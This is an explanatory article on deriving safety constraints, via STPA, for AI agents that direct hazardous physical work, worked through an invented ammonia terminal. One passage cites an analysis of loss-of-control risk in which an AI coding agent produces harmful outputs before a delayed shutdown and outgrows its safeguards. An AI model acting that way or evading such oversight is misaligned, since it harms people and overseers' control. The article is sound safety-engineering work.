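# Deriving safety constraints for AI agents that direct high-consequence physical operations

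## What it means for an AI agent to direct physical work

A directing agent is an AI system that decides which physical actions to take and orders equipment, software or people to take them. It may open a valve, change a furnace's target temperature, send a drone over a burning warehouse or tell a maintenance crew which pump to take apart. Where the work involves toxic gas, high pressure or heavy machinery, a wrong order can kill people. Engineers therefore look for safety constraints, which are conditions that the system must meet whatever the agent orders and that something other than the agent can enforce. To derive them, an analyst starts from the outcomes that the people responsible will not accept and works back to the orders that could cause those outcomes.

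Much of the vocabulary comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the practical guide to it. A pan of frying oil on a kitchen stove can illustrate the basic terms.

A loss is an outcome that those responsible will not accept, such as a burned cook. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) counts death, injury, property damage, pollution and a failed mission as losses. A hazard is a state of the system that, in the worst conditions around it, leads to a loss. Smoking oil on an unattended stove is a hazard even when nothing catches fire, because in the worst conditions it would lead to a fire.

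A control action is a command that a controller gives to a process, a machine or a person, such as turning the knob on a gas stove. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows it as one half of a loop, with feedback from the process as the other half. Turning up the gas is harmless under a pot of water but dangerous under smoking oil, so analysts call a control action unsafe only in a stated context. A safe state is a condition in which someone can leave the process without a hazard arising, such as when the gas is off and the oil is cold. Some processes can't reach a safe state quickly. For example, an aircraft at cruising height has to reach a runway and land first.

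### Directing, advising and controlling

Calling a system an "agent" does not specify how much it may do. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partner agencies in seven countries, defines AI agents as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own. This definition includes a program that reorders office paper. The term "physical AI" also lacks an agreed meaning, as *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes at the outset.

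Authority is a more useful dividing line. In the essay *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, separates what an AI system can do from what it may change. A capable system that only advises can mislead a person, but the same system with authority to alter targets, operating sequences or maintenance timing can put the plant itself into a bad condition. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits well with the definition of a hazard as a state of the plant rather than a property of a model's output.

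An adviser, then, produces recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them. A control loop lies at the other extreme. A thermostat has all the authority it needs over one heater and decides nothing except how to hold one variable at the value somebody chose, its setpoint. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, describe how the two kinds of machinery fit together. The language model, called every few seconds or minutes, picks a set of parameters θ: target values, limits, operating modes. A fast controller κ keeps those parameters fixed until the next call and computes the input *u* to the equipment from the measured state *x*, at intervals of milliseconds. Leaving out the terms for neighbouring subsystems,

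$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\, \theta_k\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}.$$

In this notation, κ is the control loop and θ_k is the latest order from a directing agent. Du and Chan add a condition under which a mistaken order does limited damage. If an error of size δ in the order changes the equipment's input by at most *L*δ, for some fixed number *L*, and the fast loop tolerates disturbances of that size, the equipment stays near its intended behaviour. They say this is a design template, not a theorem.

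Stability in this template means only that the plant settles near the target, so a loop that holds a reactor steadily at the wrong temperature is still stable. The formula also has no term for an order to a person, and sending a technician into the wrong vessel can't be treated as a small disturbance of an input.

When a crew always follows an AI's advice, it is hard to say whether the AI is advising or directing. Formally, the person decides, and Koelemij calls the human in that arrangement the final barrier between recommendation and consequence. He also acknowledges that advice shapes how operators read alarms and set priorities. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information when the system misses it, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

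An AI system is directing the work, not just advising on it, if the crew would fail to catch a bad recommendation. To catch one, the crew needs separate information, enough time and permission to refuse. The rate of agreement can't show whether the crew would catch one, because a crew that checks every recommendation against its own instruments will still agree every time if they are all sound. A site could test this by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions. If the crew carries them out, a hazard analysis should treat the system's advice as orders, whatever the manual calls the system.

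### The layers of a hazardous plant

The safety of a hazardous plant does not depend on any one controller working correctly. In a vessel that a pump fills with solvent, for example, the first layer is basic automatic control, in which a level sensor, a small computer and a valve keep the liquid at its setpoint. Operators in a control room monitor many such control loops, choose the setpoints and start or stop equipment. If the level rises past a limit, an alarm alerts the operators but takes no other action, so it protects the plant only if someone responds in time.

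If nobody responds, an independent protection system shuts the inlet. It has its own sensor, logic and valve, so the fault that let the level rise does not also disable the protection. The last layer consists of physical barriers that work without anyone making a decision, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure and a wall around the vessel that holds a spill.

A directing agent takes the operators' place above basic control, and ideally it cannot switch off anything above it. It chooses setpoints and starts pumps, and it may also do the work of a shift supervisor, such as telling a technician to open a valve by hand. This is an unusual position for a language model. CISA sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, which numbers a plant's computing from level 0, the sensors and actuators, up to levels 4 and 5, the company's business networks. Predictive machine learning typically works at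 levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A language model that directs the plant has to send orders down across the boundary between levels 4 and 3.

Adding the agent also changes the protection layers around it. The operator used to run the process and answer the alarm. If the agent takes over both jobs, a single misreading of the level can lead it to keep the pump running and dismiss the alarm that should have made it stop the pump, so control and alarm response are no longer separate layers. An agent that schedules maintenance can also affect the protection system by sending somebody to take its sensor out of service. Koelemij would allow AI to optimise, advise and coordinate, but would give it no access to shutdown logic, trip settings or independent safeguards. That rule is simple to apply to commands sent over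 a network, but harder to apply to instructions that a person carries out by hand.

### What makes an operation high-consequence

An operation is high-consequence when a mistake in it can cause a severe, irreversible loss before anyone can intervene. Ordinary supervision can catch a severe problem that develops slowly. A reservoir that overfills during three weeks of rain threatens everyone below the dam, but its engineers have three weeks to notice. A fast mistake matters little if the loss is small and easily replaced, as when an oven ruins a batch of bread in minutes and the baker can make another.

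Irreversibility takes away the second attempt. An operator can restore a wrong setpoint, whereas nobody can put escaped gas back into the pipe. Time takes away the chance to catch the mistake on its way. Correction by a person works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{loss}},$$

where the right-hand side runs from the wrong order to the loss. The left-hand side depends on the site as much as on the people. In a pilot that BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes, a Honeywell assistant at a Texas refinery forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Twelve minutes is comfortable for an operator who has to change a setpoint at the console. It is tight for one who has to find a colleague, explain the problem and have a valve closed by hand at the far end of the site.

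When the inequality fails, reviewing an order afterwards cannot replace checking it before it takes effect. Without that check, an agent that would be tolerable in a warehouse, where people learn from its errors and adjust it, is not tolerable in this case.

### From data-centre cooling to process plants

Google's data centres are an early, well-described case of AI moving from advice to control. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to apply them. The cooling systems used around 40 per cent less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get the savings without the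 manual work. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that directs the cooling of a data centre. Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system discards any action in which it has low confidence. It then selects the actions that use the least energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints that the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

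Operators could switch out of AI control at any time, and a breach of the constraints triggered an automatic, gradual return to a neutral state, from which the site could go back to its older rules. Cooling therefore had a safe state that staff already knew how to run. The engineers also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao report an improvement of 12 per cent over the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent nine months later. These are the company's own figures, and the 40 per cent savings under AI advice and the 30 per cent under direct control may not share a baseline. An overheated server hall also does much less harm than a toxic release. Other trials have used similar equipment, including an air-handling plant in Korea.

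Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several of its AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves a control policy by trial and error. Yokogawa built a simulator for this trial and error, then introduced the agents to the plant in three phases, section by section. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact beneath the agents.

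Yokogawa reports initial results of 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less power use and far fewer manual interventions. Its announcement does not include the number of orders that the safety functions had to stop, which is the figure a safety engineer would most want. The Fadhili agents narrowly meet the definition of a directing agent, since they choose among many settings but only in one unit, and they give no orders to people.

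WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that Borouge and Honeywell completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations in a live production environment at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi. The reported gains, including up to 20 per cent in efficiency, are potential, and the announcement does not specify which decisions the AI made without an operator.

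Research on language models is at an earlier stage. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a fault-handling loop for process plants. When a measurement leaves its permitted range, a language model proposes a move, a simulation of the plant tests it, and a validator compares the result with the limits. If the validator rejects the move, it sends the model the reasons, and the model tries again. If the model finds no acceptable move within a fixed number of rounds, a cautious fallback policy or a person takes over.

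The planning test used 180 randomly generated state machines, which are diagrams of operating conditions and the permitted moves between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route from fault to normal operation in every case, within five corrections. A route was valid if it used only moves in the diagram, so in a real plant the result would be only as good as the diagram. The control test used a physical laboratory kit with two heaters, and a simulation of it, where the language model performed about as well as a conventional control loop. The task was to hold an average temperature, which a thermostat can do.

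*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) gives a better example of direction. It describes five language-model agents intended for firefighting, search and rescue, and infrastructure monitoring with drones. One agent breaks an operator's spoken or written command into tasks, another finds the places on a map, and another selects drones and prepares their movements. After the operator previews and approves the plan, the software sends the commands to the drones.

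The operator here acts as a gate, a check outside the agent that can let an order through or refuse it. Whether the gate is an effective check depends on the same factors as for advice that a crew always follows, and Merritt and colleagues warn that strong alerts can narrow an operator's attention at the expense of the overall picture. They have shown the prototype controlling real ground and air vehicles, but their article is a position paper and includes no measurements of how often operators caught a bad plan.

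Research on AI agents in nuclear control rooms keeps them in an advisory role. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows the written procedure, locates the screens and buttons each step requires, and estimates how long an operator will take and how likely a slip is. It combines these estimates into a single risk figure. The system may help with moving between screens when the figure is low, but when it is high, the system may only suggest actions, with an explanation, for the operator to approve.

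The figure measures the chance of human error, so by itself it would not reveal a suggestion that is wrong for the reactor but that an unhurried operator could carry out flawlessly. The risk estimate can also take up to 150 seconds in complex scenarios, a large share of the time available in a fast-moving fault. Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a reactor simulator with graduate students. The paper gives the number of students as three in one passage and six in another, but six fits better with the roughly three hours of recordings at 20 to 40 minutes a person. The results cover workload and task times but do not show how well the gate would stop a bad suggestion.

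Commercial products for process plants also mostly advise. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* describes a tool, built partly on language models, that predicts alarms and gives operators recommendations. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) covers Emerson's new language-model agents, which work on process simulation and refinery planning under a user's direction and do not run the plant.

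The German chemical company Evonik uses models at its Marl and Antwerp sites to recommend operating conditions, based on more than a million pre-calculated simulations. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators received a dashboard based on the models. Operators still review each recommendation before adjusting anything. Evonik is now developing a way to send the results to the plant's control systems automatically, a step Google took after two years of recommendations.

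## From losses to safety constraints, step by step

When a plant sends an AI system's results straight to its controls, as Evonik plans to do, it loses the operator who could have declined a bad recommendation. Safety constraints have to replace part of that operator's judgement. STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, identifies the constraints a plant needs in four steps. First, analysts name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they diagram who controls what and what feedback comes back. Third, they check every control action in the diagram for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. Fourth, they look for reasons a controller might issue such a command and ways a safe command might go wrong on its way to the equipment.

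### Accidents without a broken part

These steps follow from a view of why accidents happen. In the traditional view, accidents result from a chain of events in which one failure leads to the next. For example, moisture in a steel tank corrodes it, the weakened metal ruptures under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. On this view, engineers prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between failures. Leveson (2013), in *An STPA Primer*, considers this adequate for the electromechanical equipment of the 1960s, when engineers could analyse parts separately and testing exposed most design errors.

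A perfectly reliable program, one that always does the same thing with the same inputs, can work exactly as specified and still cause an accident because someone specified the wrong behaviour. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident. A language model can have the same problem, and it may also behave differently when given the same inputs.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, as Leveson and Thomas describe it, is an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also made the sensors produce false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.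 The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

In another of their cases, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as a planned test required. Apparently nobody involved knew that the weapons software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live one. An agent faces the same difficulty whenever the equipment it directs can vary how it carries out an order.

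STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as its controllers, human and automatic, keep its behaviour within certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when that control is inadequate. A broken part is one of several possible reasons for inadequate control, so STAMP includes the chain-of-events model as a special case. STAMP is broad enough to fit any accident after the fact, so its practical value depends on whether it helps analysts find causes they would otherwise have missed.

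It directs them to the control loop. A controller has a control algorithm, which it uses to choose orders, and a process model, which is what it believes about the current state of the thing it controls. For a thermostat, the process model is one number. For a language-model agent, it includes the text and readings in the agent's context and whatever the agent infers from them. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents often occur when the process model is wrong, as it was on the lander.

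Protective devices have process models too, and these can be wrong. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow in a crosswind, touching down so softly that the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. Software that prevents pilots from using reverse thrust in the air therefore kept the thrust reversers closed. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. The software's constraint was sensible and outside the pilots' control, but in this case it blocked a correct command. Anyone who puts a gate between an AI agent and a plant therefore has to analyse the gate as a controller too.

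### Losses and hazards at an ammonia terminal

This example uses an invented ammonia terminal, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. Ammonia is a toxic gas under ordinary conditions, so the terminal keeps it liquid under pressure in a single tank of 500 cubic metres. A supply line brings ammonia from a factory, and a loading line takes it to ships. Pumps move it through either line at 60 cubic metres an hour, or one cubic metre a minute. Before somebody works on the loading line, a transfer can empty it back into the tank.

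A directing agent runs the terminal's daily work. It orders transfers and valve line-ups (the patterns of open and closed valves that set each transfer's route), and it assigns tasks to three crews. The operations team looks after the tank and pumps, the maintenance team repairs equipment, and the ship-loading team connects and disconnects ships.

The people responsible for the terminal will not accept three outcomes:

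- L-1: A person dies.
- L-2: Ammonia escapes in a toxic release.
- L-3: The tank suffers damage.

Leveson and Thomas treat a release from a chemical plant as a hazard rather than a loss, because the wind may carry the gas away from everyone. The terminal's owners, however, count any release as a loss, even one that blows out to sea. Their choice moves the hazards one step earlier, to states in which the ammonia is still inside the equipment and the terminal can still act to prevent a release.

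A hazard has to be a state of the system that the designers can influence and want to prevent. "The tank contains ammonia" is not a hazard, since the terminal is meant to hold ammonia. "The level gauge fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, and listing it at this stage would narrow the search, because analysts who start from a failed gauge may overlook a working gauge whose reading arrives late. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in the description of a hazard, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means.

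| Hazard | Losses | Constraint from inverting the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The tank holds more liquid than its fill limit. | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-1: The liquid in the tank must stay at or below the fill limit. |
| H-2: Ammonia is in a line that people have opened. | L-1, L-2 | SC-2: No line may contain ammonia while people have it open. |
| H-3: The tank holds ammonia without working pressure relief. | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-3: Pressure relief must work whenever the tank holds ammonia. |

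Liquid ammonia expands as it warms, so the fill limit is below 500 cubic metres to leave room for expansion. Pressure relief is the tank's last protection if the pressure rises anyway, for example because of a nearby fire.

Leveson and Thomas recommend combining hazards when there are more than about seven to ten, and splitting them later where that helps, so three can be enough to start with, even for a site like this. To split H-2, an analyst would consider what people have to control to prevent it. They have to cut the line off from the tank, empty the line, and keep it cut off until the work is finished, and each of these steps can go wrong separately.

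In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse a small application that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 145 losses for 20 groups of stakeholders and derived 1,159 hazards from them, which it and its human supervisors merged into 50. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The breadth was useful, since recommending trails during dangerous conditions was a hazard the researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated. But another of the 50 is the lack of a central dashboard. That is a missing piece of equipment, not a state that leads to a loss, so by the handbook's criteria a dashboard belongs among the possible remedies.

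### Who gives orders to whom

The second step produces a control structure, a diagram in which orders run downwards and feedback runs upwards. It shows authority and information rather than the physical connections shown in a piping diagram. The terminal's control structure can also be written as a table.

| Controller | Orders it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | Gives the agent its goals for the day; suspends the agent | The agent's plans, finished transfers, alarms |
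| Directing agent | Starts and stops transfers; sets valve line-ups; assigns and withdraws crew tasks | Tank level and pressure, positions of remote valves, task records |
| Operations team | Moves hand valves; runs pumps from a local panel | Local gauges, radio calls |
| Maintenance team | Opens, repairs and closes lines; takes equipment out of service | Gauges and gas detectors at the work site |
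| Ship-loading team | Connects and disconnects ships | Condition of the hose, messages from the ship |

Each crew appears here as a controller of equipment, but it also receives tasks from the agent. An arrow from the agent to a crew means only that the agent can give the order. Leveson and Thomas stress that such an arrow doesn't guarantee obedience, and that disobeying is sometimes right.

Analysts find the feedback a controller needs by working backwards from its responsibilities. The agent is responsible for keeping ammonia out of open lines, so its process model has to include which lines are open. The only source in the table is the task record, which shows what somebody typed into the maintenance software. No sensor at the terminal reports whether a flange, the bolted joint between two lengths of pipe, is open. Analysts can see this weakness in the diagram before they consider any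 orders. They can also see that the agent and the operations team can both run the same pumps, so one can start a pump that the other has just stopped.

Orders and feedback are sometimes hard to tell apart. When the ship-loading team radios that the ship is full, it may be reporting a fact or demanding a stop. In principle, the message is an order if the sender has authority over the receiver. In practice, misclassifying it does little harm, because an analyst who treats an order as feedback will still examine its absence or delay, but in the fourth step instead of the third.

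### When an order is unsafe

In the third step, analysts examine each control action for four ways in which it can lead to a hazard:

- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these types provably complete. An order is either given or not, and one that is given can be wrong for the situation, wrongly timed or wrong in its duration. The handbook includes errors of amount and direction in the type for giving an order, which matters for any order that contains a number. The proof covers only the types, so someone still has to think of the contexts, and a form can be completely filled in without showing that a context is missing.

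A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts. In "the agent starts a transfer through the loading line while a crew has that line open (H-2)", the controller is the agent, the order is to start a transfer, the type is giving the order, the context is the open line, and the hazard is H-2. The context has to be a real state of the plant, so "while it wrongly believes that the line is closed" doesn't qualify. That phrase describes a cause, which belongs to the fourth step. "The agent starts a transfer that poisons a technician" gives an outcome but no context, so nobody could tell from it when the agent should not start a transfer.

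| Type | Start transfer | Stop transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | U-1: The agent does not start the transfer that empties the loading line when a crew is about to open that line (H-2). | U-6: The agent does not stop a transfer into the tank when the liquid has reached the fill limit (H-1). |
| Given | U-2: The agent starts a transfer through the loading line while a crew has that line open (H-2).<br>U-3: The agent starts a transfer into the tank for more liquid than the tank has room for below the fill limit (H-1).<br>U-4: The agent starts a transfer into the empty tank while its pressure relief is out of service (H-3). | U-7: The agent stops a transfer to a ship while the supply line is still filling the tank and the liquid is at the fill limit (H-1). |
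| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | U-5: The agent starts a transfer before operators have closed the valve to a branch line that a crew has open (H-2). | U-8: The agent stops a transfer into the tank after the liquid has passed the fill limit (H-1).<br>U-9: The agent stops the transfer that empties the loading line while ammonia remains in it and a crew is about to open it (H-2). |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Not applicable: the order is a single command without a duration. | Not applicable, for the same reason. |

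The start and stop orders are momentary, like pressing a button, so neither can last too long. The transfer itself can last too long, and the table covers this as a stop order that never comes (U-6) or comes late (U-8). If the pump instead ran only while the agent held a signal on, the fourth row would have entries, such as "the agent keeps the signal on after the liquid has reached the fill limit (H-1)" and "the agent drops the signal before the loading line is empty, when a crew is about to open it (H-2)". The hazards are the same in both designs, but the effect of an agent crash differs. In the second design, a crash would drop the signal and stop the pump, which would prevent an overfilled tank but could leave ammonia in a line that a crew expects to be empty.

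An order to stop is not always safe, as U-7 shows. With 60 cubic metres an hour arriving from the factory and 60 leaving for the ship, the level stays constant. If the agent stops the flow to the ship, the level rises by a cubic metre a minute. An agent that reacts to every doubt by stopping whatever it can would sooner or later stop the outflow while the inflow continued.

Leveson and Thomas keep entries like U-6 in the table even if an independent level trip is meant to close the inlet before a hazard occurs. STPA is a worst-case analysis, and in the worst case the trip fails or does not suit the situation. Having a trip is also no reason to design a controller that overfills tanks.

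The table covers two of the agent's five kinds of order. The full analysis has four cells for every order of every controller, so the agent alone has 20, and people skip cells when they are tired. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or justify why none applies, and the tool then creates one more slot for each constraint. The runs produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots prevent mechanical omissions, but the cell for giving "start transfer" above holds three different entries, and a slot that accepts only one would lose the other two.

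### From unsafe orders to their causes

The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, which are accounts of how an unsafe control action could come about or how a hazard could arise without one. Leveson and Thomas list four general reasons a controller might give an unsafe order: it may have failed physically, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe order, or its process model may be wrong. A wrong process model can come from feedback that is false, late, misread or absent. They warn against merely listing factors such as "sensor failure", because such a list hides how several ordinary conditions can combine. Each scenario should instead explain how the causes connect and lead to the hazard.

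U-2, the transfer through an open line, could happen as follows. A maintenance crew has emptied the loading line and opened a flange to replace a gasket. The shift ends before the new gasket is in place. The maintenance software has only two states for a task, active and closed, so each crew closes its task at the end of a shift and the next crew opens a new one in the morning. During the night a ship arrives. The agent finds no active task on the loading line, so its process model shows the line as ready. It starts the transfer, and ammonia flows out of the open flange.

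No part failed in this scenario. The crew followed the handover procedure, the software stored what its designers intended, and the agent used the only feedback it had. Inverting U-2 gives a constraint on the agent, C-2: the agent must not start a transfer through a line while a crew has that line open. Even with this constraint in place, the agent would have violated it, because its feedback did not show that the line was open. The feedback therefore has to change as well.

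Ammonia can also reach an open line after a sound order. Suppose the agent sends ammonia through a different line, which a closed valve separates from the open flange. The valve's seat has worn, and ammonia leaks past it. This is a component failure, and no constraint on the agent's orders would prevent it.

U-8, the late stop, can happen even when the level gauge works, because the terminal's data system forwards a new reading to the agent only every five minutes, to save network capacity. The agent orders a stop as soon as a reading reaches the fill limit. By then the reading may be almost five minutes old, and at one cubic metre a minute the tank may hold almost five cubic metres more than the limit allows. A cautious programmer might have the agent stop earlier, but unless the reason for that margin was recorded, it would work only until somebody installed a faster pump.

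*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applies STPA to an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company, also includes a late stop. One of its unsafe control actions is a shutdown command that comes only after an instance of the agent has produced harmful outputs. The company's oversight team may have recognised the problem in time but waited for an internal decision, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. Because the analysis rests on public documents, it shows how such a delay could arise, not that one has occurred.

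The terminal's stop order may also arrive on time but have no effect. An operator has switched the supply pump to its local panel for a test and forgotten to switch it back. In this mode the pump ignores remote commands, but the agent sends the stop order and records the transfer as finished. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw in control algorithms, where the controller assumes that an earlier order succeeded, especially when no feedback would show otherwise.

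These four scenarios lead to the following constraints. Those labeled C address an unsafe control action, and those labeled SC address a hazard directly.

| Losses | Hazard | Unsafe control action | Cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-1, L-2 | H-2 | U-2 | The record of a closed task hides an open line. | C-2.1: The agent must treat a line as open until somebody at the line has confirmed that it is closed. |
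| L-1, L-2 | H-2 | None | A worn valve lets ammonia through. | SC-2.1: A single closed valve must not be all that separates ammonia from an open line. |
| L-1, L-2, L-3 | H-1 | U-8 | The level reading is up to five minutes old. | C-8.1: The agent must not continue a transfer on a level reading so old that the liquid could have reached the fill limit since. |
| L-1, L-2, L-3 | H-1 | None | The pump ignores remote commands in local mode. | SC-1.1: A stop order must stop the flow into the tank in every mode of the pump. |

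Each row shows how a constraint was derived and, read from right to left, why the terminal needs it. This traceability helps when something changes. If the terminal buys a pump that moves 120 cubic metres an hour, an engineer can find C-8.1 through its hazard and see that a five-minute-old reading can now be off by up to ten cubic metres. If a manager wants to drop C-2.1 because it keeps ships waiting, the row shows that dropping it could kill people. The manager may still have a better way to prevent H-2, and the row shows what that alternative would have to achieve.

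The trace also helps to find gaps in the list of hazards. Suppose an analyst notes that the agent could send a technician to the top of the tank during a thunderstorm. This is plainly dangerous, yet it leads to none of the three hazards. Leveson and Thomas take such a case as a sign that a hazard is missing. The team would add a fourth, perhaps "a person is in a place where the weather can injure them", and then recheck the agent's other orders against it. Although the steps are listed in order, analysts regularly return to earlier ones.

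### Three kinds of constraint

The constraints so far have different sources and purposes. SC-1 to SC-3 came from inverting the hazards. They apply to the whole terminal, whether a person, an agent or a worn valve threatens to break them, and they stay valid if the owners replace the agent. Leveson and Thomas say that such constraints should not prescribe a solution, since choosing equipment early can hide better options. But because SC-2 is so general, it doesn't give any particular controller a task. If three crews and an agent share responsibility for keeping ammonia out of open lines, each can assume that one of the others has checked.

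A constraint on one controller's actions removes this ambiguity. C-2 names the agent, one order and the context in which the agent must not give it. A gate can check an order against a constraint in this form if it has trustworthy information about the context. But C-2 does not bind the operations team, which can start the same pump from its local panel. The analysts have to repeat the third step for that team, and will probably get a nearly identical constraint that names the team instead of the agent.

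Inverting U-6 gives the constraint that the agent must stop a transfer into the tank when the liquid reaches the fill limit. A gate that only approves or refuses orders can't enforce this, because in the dangerous case the agent sends no order. Something else has to detect that the order is missing and stop the pump. U-1 raises the same problem.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) encountered both situations when they adapted STPA to software agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Their example agent reschedules calendar meetings and emails the participants about the changes. They turned the requirement that emails must not reveal private information into a list of data flows to block. They turned the requirement that every participant must learn of a change into an action that has to follow each calendar update. They want software independent of the agent to intercept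 every request before it takes effect. So far they have checked their rules in a formal model of the calendar agent, which is much easier to describe completely than a terminal with hand valves.

The remaining kind of constraint applies once a hazard exists. Carlucci and colleagues write both an inverted hazard and a constraint of this kind for their coding agent. The inverted hazard requires safeguards that match or exceed the deployed model's abilities at all times. The other constraint requires the company to detect when the model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Leveson and Thomas likewise require a chemical plant to detect a release and limit the harm, even though another constraint forbids the release.

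For the terminal, these constraints are:

- R-1: If the liquid passes the fill limit, the terminal must detect this, stop the inflow and bring the level back down.
- R-2: If ammonia enters an open line, the terminal must detect it, cut off the flow and get people away.
- R-3: If the tank loses its pressure relief while it holds ammonia, the terminal must detect this, stop adding ammonia, and either restore the relief or empty the tank.

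Listing them side by side shows conflicts that are not visible when each hazard is considered alone. The obvious way to satisfy R-1 is to pump the excess through the loading line to a ship, which would violate SC-2 if a crew has that line open. An agent that knew only about the overfilled tank could follow its instructions and still replace one hazard with another. R-3 depends on time, because a nearly full tank takes about eight hours to empty at 60 cubic metres an hour. Until the tank is empty or the relief works again, the terminal has no safe state to go to.

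## Why an AI agent gives unsafe orders

The general causes that analysts look for in STPA's fourth step, such as a wrong process model, also apply to a language-model agent. But a language model can go wrong in ways that a thermostat or a trained operator does not, so analysts have to add these causes to the search. Each one suggests a further constraint for the ammonia terminal, labelled A because it applies to the agent whatever order it gives.

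### A process model made of text

A thermostat overwrites its old measurement when it takes a new one. A language model's process model is the text in its context, and a new reading adds a line to that text without removing the old reading, so the language model may act on either.

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) measured how often agents answer incorrectly because a file changed after they read it. They set 40 questions for an agent to answer from a folder of documents. In each task, they altered an important sentence, let the agent read it, and then restored the original. The agent could reopen the file. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files were not altered. Notifying the agents that the file had changed raised their scores only to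 26, 23 and 31, respectively.

The proposed remedy, Concord, links each passage in the context to its source. When the source changes, Concord corrects the passage, or removes it and tells the agent to read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions. Every task was built to include a stale sentence, so the scores do not show how often agents encounter one in ordinary work. Concord also has to detect the change. Software can report an edit to a file, but when a crew unbolts a flange at the terminal, no file changes until somebody types an entry.

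*Physical AI* proposes an age limit for each observation, which depends on what the agent uses it for. If a sensor took a reading at time $t_s$ and the clocks may disagree by $\varepsilon$, an order may rely on the reading at time $t$ only while

$$(t - t_s) + \varepsilon \le \Delta_{\max}.$$

For a transfer into the terminal's tank, the limit $\Delta_{\max}$ on a reading's age is the room left below the fill limit divided by the flow. If the last reading left room for three cubic metres and the pump delivers one a minute, the reading can be used for three minutes, or two and a half if the clocks may differ by 30 seconds. The next reading may be five minutes away, so the pump has to stop before that reading arrives. The time the model spends composing an order also counts, because the reading must still be recent enough when the equipment acts.

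A-1 requires every order to expire once a reading it depends on is too old to rule out a hazard. This extends C-8.1, which covers only transfers into the tank. The terminal also has to decide what happens when an order expires, because stopping a transfer is not always safe (U-7).

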